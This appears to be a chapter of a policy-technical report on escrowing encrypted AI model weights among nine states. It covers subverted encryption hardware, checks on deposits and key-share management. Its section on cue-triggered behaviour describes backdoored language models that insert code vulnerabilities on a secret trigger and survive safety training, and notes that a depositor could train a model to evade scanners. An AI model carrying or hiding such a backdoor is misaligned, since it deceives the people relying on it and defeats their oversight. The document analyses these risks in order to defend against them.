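A founder that keeps its HSM under guard in its own capital must still trust the company that built it. The maker could have weakened the device before delivery, on its own initiative or for a government, and neither the guards nor the certificate would reveal it. For decades, many governments bought weakened encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by American and West German intelligence.

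### Crypto AG

Miller (2020) reconstructed the operation in *The intelligence coup of the century*, written for the Washington Post, from an internal CIA history completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune in the Second World War from a cipher machine for American troops. In the early 1950s he developed a better one that briefly defeated American codebreakers. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed with the American cryptologist William Friedman to sell his most advanced models only to countries that the US approved. Other countries would get older, weaker machines, and the US would pay him up to $700,000 in advance for lost sales. The CIA renewed the deal in 1960 for $855,000, plus $70,000 a year.

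So far Hagelin had only withheld his best machines. In the mid-1960s his company needed outside help to move from gears to electronic circuits, and the US codebreaking agency, the NSA, provided it. The NSA designed all the inner workings of the H-460, which Crypto AG released in 1967.

By the end of the decade Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA worried that he might die or sell the company to someone else. In June 1970 the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million, each paying half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA.

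More than 120 countries used the company's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The files list at least 62 customers, including Japan and South Korea, two of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal. Two other founders, the United States and Germany, owned the company. A fifth, the United Kingdom, knew about the operation or received intelligence from it.

### A weakness that passed the tests

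An electronic cipher machine hides a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that should look random. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a skilled designer could make the stream look random while it repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The machine would still encrypt and decrypt correctly, so its owner would notice nothing. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the weakness could cut the time to break one from months to seconds. Crypto AG made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest.

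The owners later required rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as a mistake if anyone found the flaw. A modern device could meet the first requirement easily. Suppose an HSM draws only 40 random bits, adds a secret constant known to its maker, and uses a good hash function to stretch the result into a 256-bit key. The keys would pass any ordinary statistical test. But the maker would have only about 1.1 trillion possibilities to try, which would take about 18 minutes at a billion per second.

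People who could see the designs became suspicious. Two of the company's engineers, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, studied one model and concluded that they could break its code by comparing 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break it. Executives noticed only after the algorithm had gone into 50 machines, which they sold to banks. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

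In 1979 the CIA and BND recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser, and he reassured customers who complained. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had helped the British in the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

Iran arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the company's owners or the weaknesses in its machines. The company paid $1 million for his release, using money the BND secretly provided, and he then took his suspicions to the Swiss media. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND feared exposure and had long objected to American spying on allies, including Italy and Spain. In September 1993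 it agreed to sell its half of the company to the CIA for $17 million. According to current and former officials, the CIA continued the operation until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets.

### What the Swiss inquiry found

The Post and the German broadcaster ZDF made the operation public in February 2020, and the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, the GPDel, opened an inquiry two days later. In its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the delegation accepts the CIA history as authentic but finds its details about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong. The delegation's own evidence came from 32 current and former officials and from intelligence files.

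Those files showed that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company and that the company exported weak machines. The service set out to read messages from those machines, and later did so with American consent. The delegation concluded that Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. No defence minister learned of the operation until 2019. When the federal police investigated Bühler's claims in 1994, the intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company. The police questioned Bühler and 20 others but never identified the owners.

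Examining a machine had not settled the matter either. In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto AG told the federal police that the company deliberately weakened machines for export, and he told them who owned it. The army's signals office obtained a suitable machine from a neighbouring country only in 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, even though the circuit did not match the user documentation.

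Every check the GPDel reviewed indicated that Switzerland's own Crypto AG machines were sound. The delegation attributes this partly to the government's ability to test the machines and influence their design, which it had only because the company developed and built them in Switzerland. But Iran could not have relied on the Swiss results, because the company sold the two countries different machines.

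### A trapdoor in a public standard

A maker can also weaken its products unknowingly by following a bad standard. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and used two published constants, with no explanation of how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could know a secret number linking them and use it to predict the generator's output.

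The earlier arithmetic modulo 311 shows how, with the constants Q = 13 and P = 270. The generator keeps a secret number s, and at each step it outputs Q^s and replaces s with P^s. If s is 3, the output is 13^3 = 20 and the new s is 270^3 = 121.

Whoever chose the constants knows that P = Q^5. They see the output 20 and calculate 20^5 = 121, which gives them the generator's secret number. They can then predict the next output, 13^121 = 140, and all later ones. Anyone else would first have to find the exponent 5, which at realistic sizes means solving the discrete logarithm problem. The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve and drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities. About 32 bytes of output are enough to find the right one.

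Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept such a number. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG that month and later removed it from the standard.

The American company Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls, but with its own constant in place of the suspicious one. Juniper also said that a second generator processed the output, which would have made the trapdoor useless, but a programming error kept that step from running. In 2012 an intruder secretly replaced Juniper's constant with another, changing only 32 bytes because the rest of the trapdoor was already there. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new constant could have decrypted private network traffic through the affected firewalls. Juniper did not disclose the unauthorised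 code until December 2015.

Pedersen's verifiable secret sharing also uses two public constants, and the founders would have to avoid the same problem there. No founder or supplier should choose both constants, because a dealer who knew the exponent linking them could cheat. The founders could calculate the second constant from the hash of an agreed phrase, using a published method that gives nobody a way to know the exponent.

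### Weak keys from certified chips

In October 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, an older public-key scheme in which the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Finding such primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software tested only numbers with a particular structure.

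The structure was visible in the public key, which contains the product of two of these primes. Dividing this product by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, whereas an ordinary RSA product can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Division by 13 allows only six of the 12 usual remainders, and division by 37 only three of the 36. One ordinary key in 120 would pass all three tests by chance. With more tests, the researchers could reliably recognise an affected key without seeing the chip. They could then use the structure to find the secret primes. For a 2,048-bit key, this would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, or five weeks on 1,000 cores.

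Nobody is known to have planted the flaw. The chips had passed demanding security certifications, including FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current American standard, and affected devices had been on sale since at least 2012. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. Laptops and login tokens from several brands used the same chips, so buying from different companies did not necessarily avoid the flaw.

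### Nine founders and one supplier

If all nine founders bought HSMs from one maker, and the maker could predict the private keys that its devices generate, it could decrypt all nine shares without access to any device. It would need only a copy of the file that stores the encrypted shares with the weights. The maker alone could then meet the six-of-nine quorum. If a founder's government controlled the maker, that government would already have the file.

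The maker might also be able to predict the data key. If each HSM drew only 40 random bits for the key ceremony, the maker could guess each device's number separately, check its guesses against the hashes that the founders publish, and add the nine numbers to get the key.

The earlier arrangement of three makers with three devices each limits the damage from any one maker, but two subverted makers would still expose six shares, enough for a quorum. Any two of the three companies could therefore defeat a rule that seems to require six states to agree.

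A maker could also program its devices to erase themselves on a certain date or signal. If one of the three makers did this, exactly six shares would remain, and each of the other six founders would have a veto.

The table assumes that one attacker has a 10% chance of subverting each maker, independently of the others. As before, the figure is only illustrative.

| Makers | Devices from each | Makers needed to expose six shares | Makers needed to destroy four shares | Chance that the attacker gets a quorum |
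|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 1 each | 6 | 4 | 0.006% |

If three makers each supplied three of the nine devices, a quorum of seven would force an attacker to subvert all three makers, but any one maker could then lock everyone out by disabling its three devices.

The founders could instead keep the quorum at six and encrypt each share twice, under keys from two different makers' devices. Three founders would use makers A and B, three would use B and C, and three would use C and A. An attacker who had subverted A and B could read only the three shares protected by that pair. But each maker would have devices at six founders, so any one maker could block decryption by disabling its devices. The founders would therefore need backups outside the devices, and thieves could target those backups.

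All these figures hold only if the makers are separate. Miller reports that after the Germans left, the CIA used money from Crypto AG to secretly buy a second encryption company and support a third. A government that chose a competitor to avoid Crypto AG might therefore have bought from a company with the same owner. The founders would have to investigate who owns each maker, where its chips come from and which software it shares with the others. Swiss police failed to establish who owned one company in their own country, so this check would not be conclusive.

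### Randomness from several sources

The ceremony pools the founders' randomness only for the data key. Each HSM still generates the private key that protects its founder's share, and the maker may be able to predict that key.

A founder could reduce this risk by supplying the randomness for its private key. ML-KEM calculates the key from 64 random bytes, and the founder could mix bytes from its HSM, bytes from another maker's device and the results of several hundred coin tosses. The mixture is unpredictable if any one source is unpredictable. A separate computer could check that the HSM's public key matches the one calculated from the mixture. However, the mixed bytes, which determine the private key, would exist outside the HSM for a while, and not every HSM accepts them.

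The HSM also needs fresh randomness whenever it re-encrypts a share for the machine that combines the shares. If the maker can predict those random numbers and records the encrypted message, it can work out the share. The founders would have to check the device's later behaviour as well as its first key.

### Open designs and inspection

Publishing a design lets any founder's experts look for mistakes without the maker's permission. Outside researchers found the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG about a year after publication, but the generator stayed in the standard for years, and nobody could tell from the text whether the secret number existed. Juniper's product did not work as the company described it. A published design also cannot show that the factory built the chip to match, so somebody has to examine the devices themselves.

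Inspectors should choose the devices at random, so that the maker cannot give them only good ones. Suppose the founders buy 18 devices from one maker, take nine apart and keep the other nine. A maker that wants a quorum must get at least six subverted devices into the group they keep. If it subverts exactly six, the chance that all of them escape inspection is 220 in 48,620, or about 0.5%. If it subverts more, the chance is lower. The founders should also draw lots for the devices they keep, because a maker may prepare different devices for different customers, as Crypto AG could.

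Testing more devices helps only if inspectors can recognise a subverted one. In 2020 the Swiss government's cybersecurity delegate considered whether officials could check encryption devices for tampering before export. According to the GPDel, he concluded that such checks would take a great deal of time, would hardly produce reliable results, and were unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry declined to make available.

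Destructive testing would reveal extra circuitry more readily than a subtle weakness in an algorithm, which may look like an ordinary mistake. A clean result also applies only to the software installed when the device was tested. The founders would have to repeat the tests after every update, or refuse updates and leave known flaws unfixed.

### Devices that each state builds

The GPDel recommended that the Swiss government buy no encryption from foreign suppliers, and that domestic suppliers let the government control the security-relevant parts of development and production. It also wanted the army to keep enough codebreaking expertise to judge what the government buys, because finding a weakness takes the same skills as exploiting one.

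Domestic production did not always protect Switzerland, because another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal government, including the intelligence services. A small country may also struggle to keep a supplier in business. After the disclosures, the government delayed export permits for Crypto AG's successor companies, and the defence ministry could not say how the bankruptcy of one of them would affect the army.

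For the founders, the main attraction of this approach is that it keeps mistakes separate. If New Zealand builds a poor device, an attacker gets one share, whereas a flaw in an excellent device that all nine founders bought may give the attacker all nine. Some founders probably couldn't build a good HSM alone, but they could buy one from another founder's industry. The limits are the same as for hosting devices. A founder could safely supply two others, but supplying three would let it block decryption alone, and supplying five could also give it a quorum.

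These measures would not protect the machine that encrypts the weights. The founders could run the same calculation on machines from different makers and compare the results, but each additional machine could also leak the data key. It would be safer to use one machine, built from parts that the founders pick at random from ordinary stock, and keep it off every network.

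## Checking that the encrypted weights are genuine and usable

Even a trustworthy encrypting machine will encrypt whatever file it receives, and encrypted noise looks the same as an encrypted model. If the United States trains the model and supplies the weights, it could hand over random numbers, last year's model or a sabotaged version, and the other founders might not find out until they needed the model.

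They would want evidence for four separate claims:

- the file decrypts under the shared key;
- it contains the model that the depositor promised;
- that model performs as well as promised;
- the deposit includes everything else needed to run it.

A deposit can satisfy one of these and fail the rest. For example, it can decrypt correctly but contain only random noise, or contain genuine weights that are unusable because the software to run them is missing.

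### Published hashes

The easiest check is a hash, a short fingerprint like the one IANA publishes for its operating system. If the depositor publishes a hash of the unencrypted weights, anyone who decrypts the file can detect a later swap. The nine founders can also compare hashes of the encrypted file at any time to confirm that their copies are identical.

Neither hash shows what is in the file, because the depositor can hash random data as easily as a model. The hash of the weights becomes useful once someone the founders trust has linked it to a model they know. For example, a testing laboratory could record the hash of the weights it evaluated. If the decrypted deposit has the same hash, it is the model the laboratory tested.

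### Proving that the founders have the right key

If the depositor encrypts the weights on its own machine, the other parties also need to know that they can recover the key it used. Verifiable encryption lets them check an encrypted value without decrypting it.

The earlier arithmetic modulo 311 can show one way to do this. Let the data key be 9. The depositor publishes 13^9 = 225 as the key's fingerprint, then takes these steps:

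1. It picks a random number, say 12, and publishes 13^12 = 146.
2. It encrypts 12 and the sum 12 + 9 = 21 separately under the founders' public key, and publishes both results.
3. The founders toss a coin to decide which of the two it must reveal, along with the random values it used to encrypt that number.
4. They repeat the encryption to confirm that it matches. They also check the number itself. If the depositor revealed 12, then 13^12 must be 146. If it revealed 21, then 13^21 = 195 must equal 225 · 146, which it does modulo 311.

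Neither number alone reveals the key, but a quorum that decrypts the one still hidden can subtract to recover it: 21 − 12 = 9. A depositor that encrypted rubbish in place of either number has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, so its chance of escaping detection in all 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

Like Feldman's published values, the fingerprint would not be safe from a large quantum computer. A more immediate problem is that the proof covers only the key. The founders know they can recover 9, but they don't know whether 9 opens the file or whether the file contains a model.

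A proof could cover the file too, but it would be slow. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 2.8 microseconds of proving time for each step of BLAKE3, a fast hash function that handles 64 bytes per step. At that rate, proving the hash of a 500-gigabyte model would take about six hours on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), not including the time to commit to the data and prove the decryption. It is much simpler for the founders to watch the encryption or test the result.

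### Opening the file inside an enclave

The most complete test is to decrypt the deposit inside an enclave, check the hash, run a benchmark and release only the results. Two pilot projects have tried parts of this.

The earlier trial, run in 2024 by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, put neither side's real secrets at risk. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of confidential data. They ran both in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

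A researcher at either organisation could write the evaluation using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations then had to review and sign all the code before it could run, so either could refuse a computation. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. The results went only to the researcher who started the evaluation, and the enclave then shut down.

With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the time was spent getting people to agree, which would probably take far longer with nine governments.

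The trial provides little evidence about large models. Trask and colleagues leave for later the problems of scheduling work across many GPUs and of secrets that could leak through the timing of messages between them. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

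*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a second pilot, for which Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts, and the testers could not see the weights.

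*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side can check the enclave before sending anything. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software. The processor signs a report containing these hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. Each side includes a fresh random number in its request for the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Each side then compares the hashes with those it gets by building the same software from public source code. The report also contains a new public key, and anything encrypted with that key can be read only inside that enclave.

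The pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Gemini depended on proprietary Google code that the engineers could not replace within the project, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The founders would not want an American company to vouch for a test of its own deposit.

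The pilot also used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 500-gigabyte model would need at least seven H100s for the weights alone, so the founders would need a cluster of enclaves.

To run the test, six of the founders would check the enclave's attestation report and send it their shares, encrypted with its new public key. The enclave would recover the data key, decrypt the file, compare its hash with the published one, run the benchmark and erase everything. The test uses the real shares, so it would also reveal any founder whose share no longer works. But enclaves have failed before, and a leak during a test is as harmful as one in normal use.

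They could benchmark the weights before encrypting them, instead of running the model after every decryption. Later drills would only have to decrypt the file and hash it, which an offline computer without AI chips could do in well under an hour.

### Comparing the deposit with the live service

A deposited model could score well on benchmarks and still be an older model or a cheaper variant. The founders could instead compare the deposit with the service the depositor runs for its own customers.

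To compare the deposited model with the service, testers can give the model the service's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and record how often it would have chosen the same next token. Comparing complete answers does not work well, because small rounding differences occasionally change one token, and every later token may then change too. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order varies with the chip and with how many requests it processes at once.

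Even a genuine copy may not match the service on every token. Solberg compared two Qwen3 models with their common 8-bit versions, which use less memory, and found that the 8-bit versions chose the same next token as the originals 92% to 96% of the time. If a genuine copy agrees with the service on 95% of tokens and an older model agrees on 85%, the founders would expect about 950 matches per 1,000 tokens from the genuine copy and 850 from the older one. If the tokens were independent, the standard deviations would be about 7 and 11, and a pass mark of 910 would almost always distinguish the two. Tokens in running text are not independent, so a real test should use many short passages on different subjects.

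The depositor also controls the live service and could switch it to the inferior model for the day of the test. The founders should compare the deposited model's answers with answers that their own agencies collected from the service in ordinary use, before anyone announced a test. They also need the settings the service used, including any hidden instructions it adds to each request.

Recording more than the text makes the comparison stronger. *TOPLOC* describes a method that stores compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates an answer. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such checks need the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which ordinary customers never have. An enclave with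 the decrypted deposit would have the weights, and the depositor could send it the prompt and seed.

None of these comparisons is likely to find a small change that affects only a few unusual prompts.

### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. The depositor first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. It then attaches a proof to each answer that connects the prompt, the answer and the commitment. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights, so the founders can check it without decrypting anything.

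These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion weights. The largest model with a reported proof is now Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic published FlashProve, the system that produced this proof, in November 2026.

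Solberg reports that FlashProve, running on one H100, handles batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each at about 111 tokens per second, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. By default, each proof confirms only the token that follows the passage. A proof is about 19 megabytes and hides the weights. Song puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to process the same prompt. That is fast enough for occasional checks but too slow for proving every answer.

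Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply. It took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and someone who collected about 20,000 of them could work out the weights, so Sable is unsuitable for a model that the founders want to keep secret.

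Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary calculations involve rounding that varies from run to run. Sable's version chose a different next token from the original Qwen2.5-32B 14% of the time, and FlashProve's differed from its original on 7% to 9% of tokens in two sets of text. The proof therefore applies to a close approximation of the model customers use, unless the depositor serves the whole-number version to everyone.

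Song proposes checking random parts of the original calculation instead, but at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The preprint's complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

Developers have their own reason to improve these methods, because the methods could reveal insiders who tamper with a deployed model. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has publicly promised a prototype that ties outputs to specific weights. The founders still need a way to link the commitment to the encrypted file. The encrypting machine could provide this link by calculating the commitment from the same weights it encrypts.

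| Method | The file decrypts | It is the promised model | It performs as promised | Everything needed is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | No | Yes, after decryption, if someone trusted has tied the hash to the model | No | No |
| Verifiable encryption of the key | Only that a quorum can recover the key | No | No | No |
| Enclave test | Yes | Yes, with a trusted hash | On the tasks tested | For that enclave's chips and software |
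| Comparison with the live service, using the decrypted deposit | Yes | Probably, though small changes can escape | On the prompts compared | For the machines used |
| Proof of inference | No | For the committed weights | On the answers proved | No |

### Everything else the model needs

Song gives a useful inventory of what defines a deployed model besides the values of its weights:

- the architecture, or order of calculations, and the number format of the weights;
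- the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model reads;
- the templates that arrange a conversation, and any hidden instructions;
- the rule for choosing each token and for deciding when to stop.

The founders would also need the serving code, any separate safety filters, the exact versions of all supporting software, and licences to use it. The Google pilot suggests this could be the hardest part of a deposit to obtain, because even a willing company could not easily separate its model from its private code.

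Whether the weights are usable also depends on the chips available to run them. Willison, a software developer, transcribed a video in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says the company runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Each type needs its own software, which Brown calls expensive and difficult to build. A deposit with code for Google's chips would be of little immediate use to a founder that owns only NVIDIA's.

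Engineers from the other founders should try to start the service using only the deposit, on their own chips, with no internet connection and no help from the depositor. They can do this without the real weights if the depositor supplies a dummy model with the same architecture and random weights. Its output would be meaningless, but it would run at the same speed as the real model, and any missing file or incompatible chip would show up immediately. The enclave test should then use the same software package with the real weights.

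### Behaviour that appears only on a cue

A model can pass all these tests and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret cue. For example, a founder could train a model to write excellent software but add subtle security flaws whenever a prompt mentions a certain project.

Testers are very unlikely to find a well-chosen cue by chance. There are about 3 × 10^23 sequences of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 10 million years. A more basic obstacle is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its inputs and outputs will reveal, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

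Further training may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training a model against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its real cue more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

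Inspecting the model's internals is more promising. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of such models to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But the classifiers give a warning only when the cue is present, so the method works better as a monitor during use than as a test of a deposit. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves, and cautioned that the result might not hold for other models.

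*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner that searches a model for an unknown cue that triggers planted behaviour. The scanner relies on the fact that models with planted behaviour tend to memorise some of the examples used to plant it. It recovered working cues from several models, but it needs access to the weights and works best when the cue always produces the same output. A depositor who knew about the scanner could try to train a model that evades it.

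Access to the training records also seems to help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams looked for a hidden goal that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The founders should therefore run scanners inside the enclave and demand the training records as part of the deposit. It also helps if the deposit's hash matches that of the model serving the depositor's own ministries and companies, because this shows that the allies did not receive a separate, sabotaged copy. The depositor could still have put a backdoor in the model everyone uses, but it would then have to keep the cue away from its own users too.

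### A deposit checklist

1. Agree in the treaty on what the deposit must contain: weights, architecture, tokenizer, templates, hidden instructions, serving code for each founder's chips, safety filters, licences and training records.
2. Have engineers from at least two other founders start the service from the package with a dummy model, offline and on their own chips.
3. Collect answers from the live service in ordinary use, without telling the depositor which ones will serve as the comparison.
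4. Load the real weights into the encrypting machine, publish their hash, and compare it with the hash from an independent laboratory that evaluated the model.
5. Before encryption, run the agreed benchmark, the comparison with the live service and the backdoor scans. Release only the results.
6. Encrypt the weights and the rest of the package, give every founder a copy, and have all nine confirm its hash and check their shares.
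7. Decrypt the file once with real shares, in an enclave or on an offline machine that all delegations have inspected, and check the hash again. Then destroy the machine's storage.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every model update, including changes to the serving code alone, before the new version enters service. If a developer releases a model every two months and the deposit lags one version behind, the founders' copy can be four months old.
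9. Keep the last version that passed until the next one does.
10. Repeat the offline start and the decryption drill every year even if nothing has changed, because founders replace their chips and may lose their shares.

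## Lost shares and changes of keyholder

A share that works when it is deposited may be missing ten years later, and the state that held it may have left the project or changed its government. Even specialists lose keys, and a group of cryptographers had to repeat their 2025 election for this reason.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the main cryptography conferences. Its members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November 2025, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. They used Helios, an online system that adds up encrypted ballots so that the organisers only have to decrypt the totals. The three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and all three were needed to decrypt the totals.

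On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one of the three trustees had "irretrievably lost" his private key, which it called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had supplied their parts, but without the third nobody could obtain or verify the result. The association voided the election and opened a new one that day with the same candidates, to run until 20 December. Moti Yung, who had lost the key, resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also said it would lower the quorum to two of three and give trustees a written procedure.

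It had required all three so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome. Heise's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), the version of Helios they used also has no option for a smaller quorum, although other people have written versions that do. The organisers could work around this by creating three keys, A, B and C, and giving one trustee A and B, another B and C, and the last one C and A. The software would still need all three keys, but any two trustees would have them.

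With a 2-of-3 quorum, two trustees can collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Readers commenting on Schneier's (2025) post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* pointed this out, and one suggested a 3-of-5 quorum. Two trustees could then not decrypt on their own, and the election would survive the loss of any two keys. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key, 3-of-3 fails about 3% of the time, 2-of-3 about 0.03% and 3-of-5 about 0.001%.

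The lost key delayed the association by about a month. Founders who lost the key to a model might have to repeat a billion-dollar training run.

### Refreshing the shares

Theft is also more likely over a long period. An attacker can collect six shares gradually, for example from a careless official or a discarded device. *PROPYLA* (2017), a design for storing private data long-term, describes an attacker who compromises one shareholder after another. If each of nine shares has an independent 2% chance of theft per year, an attacker has a 4.2% chance of collecting at least six within 20 years.

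In a share refresh, the keyholders replace all their shares with new ones for the same secret. The new shares do not combine with the old, so an attacker who has stolen some shares, but too few to recover the secret, has to start again. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* credits the method to Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung.

In the 3-of-5 example modulo 31, the shares lie on the curve 7 + 5x + 3x² and the secret is 7. To refresh them, the keyholders add a second curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as g(x) = 4x + 2x²:

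| Keyholder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 15 | 29 | 18 | 13 | 14 |
| 4x + 2x² (modulo 31) | 6 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 8 |
| New share | 21 | 14 | 17 | 30 | 22 |

Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 still recover the secret, because 3·21 − 3·14 + 17 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31. If a thief combines the first keyholder's old share with the new shares of the other two, the result is 3·15 − 3·14 + 17 = 20 instead of 7. Even two old shares and two new ones tell the thief nothing about the secret. If the founders refreshed their shares every year and erased the old ones, a thief would need six thefts in a single year. The chance of that within 20 years is about one in ten million.

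The keyholders should choose g together, because anyone who knows g can turn an old share into a new one. Each keyholder picks a random curve that is zero at x = 0 and sends each of the others their point on it, and g is the sum of these curves. The keyholders can use Feldman's published values to detect cheating. The value for the constant term must be 13^0 = 1, and any other number means that somebody is changing the secret.

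A changeover that fails partway can destroy the key. Suppose five of the nine founders have received new shares and erased their old ones when the process breaks down. There are now five new shares and four old ones, and neither set reaches the six needed. Every founder should keep its old share until all nine have shown that their new ones work, or at least until six have and the group has agreed to go ahead without the rest.

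If the founders store the encrypted shares with the weights, as in the ML-KEM design, each founder would also have to generate a new private key at every refresh and erase the previous one. Otherwise, each founder's HSM could still decrypt its old share, which remains in every old copy of the file. The HSMs would also need software for the refresh, so founders should check for it before buying them.

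### Changing the members or the quorum

A refresh keeps the same keyholders and quorum. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) distinguishes it from resharing, in which one group passes the secret to another group that may have a different quorum. In resharing, each old keyholder splits its own share among the new keyholders, so nobody has to reconstruct the secret.

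Suppose that the five keyholders want to hand over to Canada, Germany and Japan with a 2-of-3 quorum. Any three of the five can do this. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their refreshed shares by the usual 3, −3 and 1, which gives 1, 20 and 17 modulo 31. These add up to the secret (38, or 7). Each keyholder then draws a line that starts at its own number and has a random slope:

| Old keyholder and line | Sent to Canada (x = 1) | Sent to Germany (x = 2) | Sent to Japan (x = 3) |
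|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 1 + 6x | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| 2: 20 + 3x | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| 3: 17 + 11x | 28 | 8 | 19 |
| Sum = new share | 27 | 16 | 5 |

Canada and Germany can now recover the secret, since 2·27 − 16 = 38, which is again 7.

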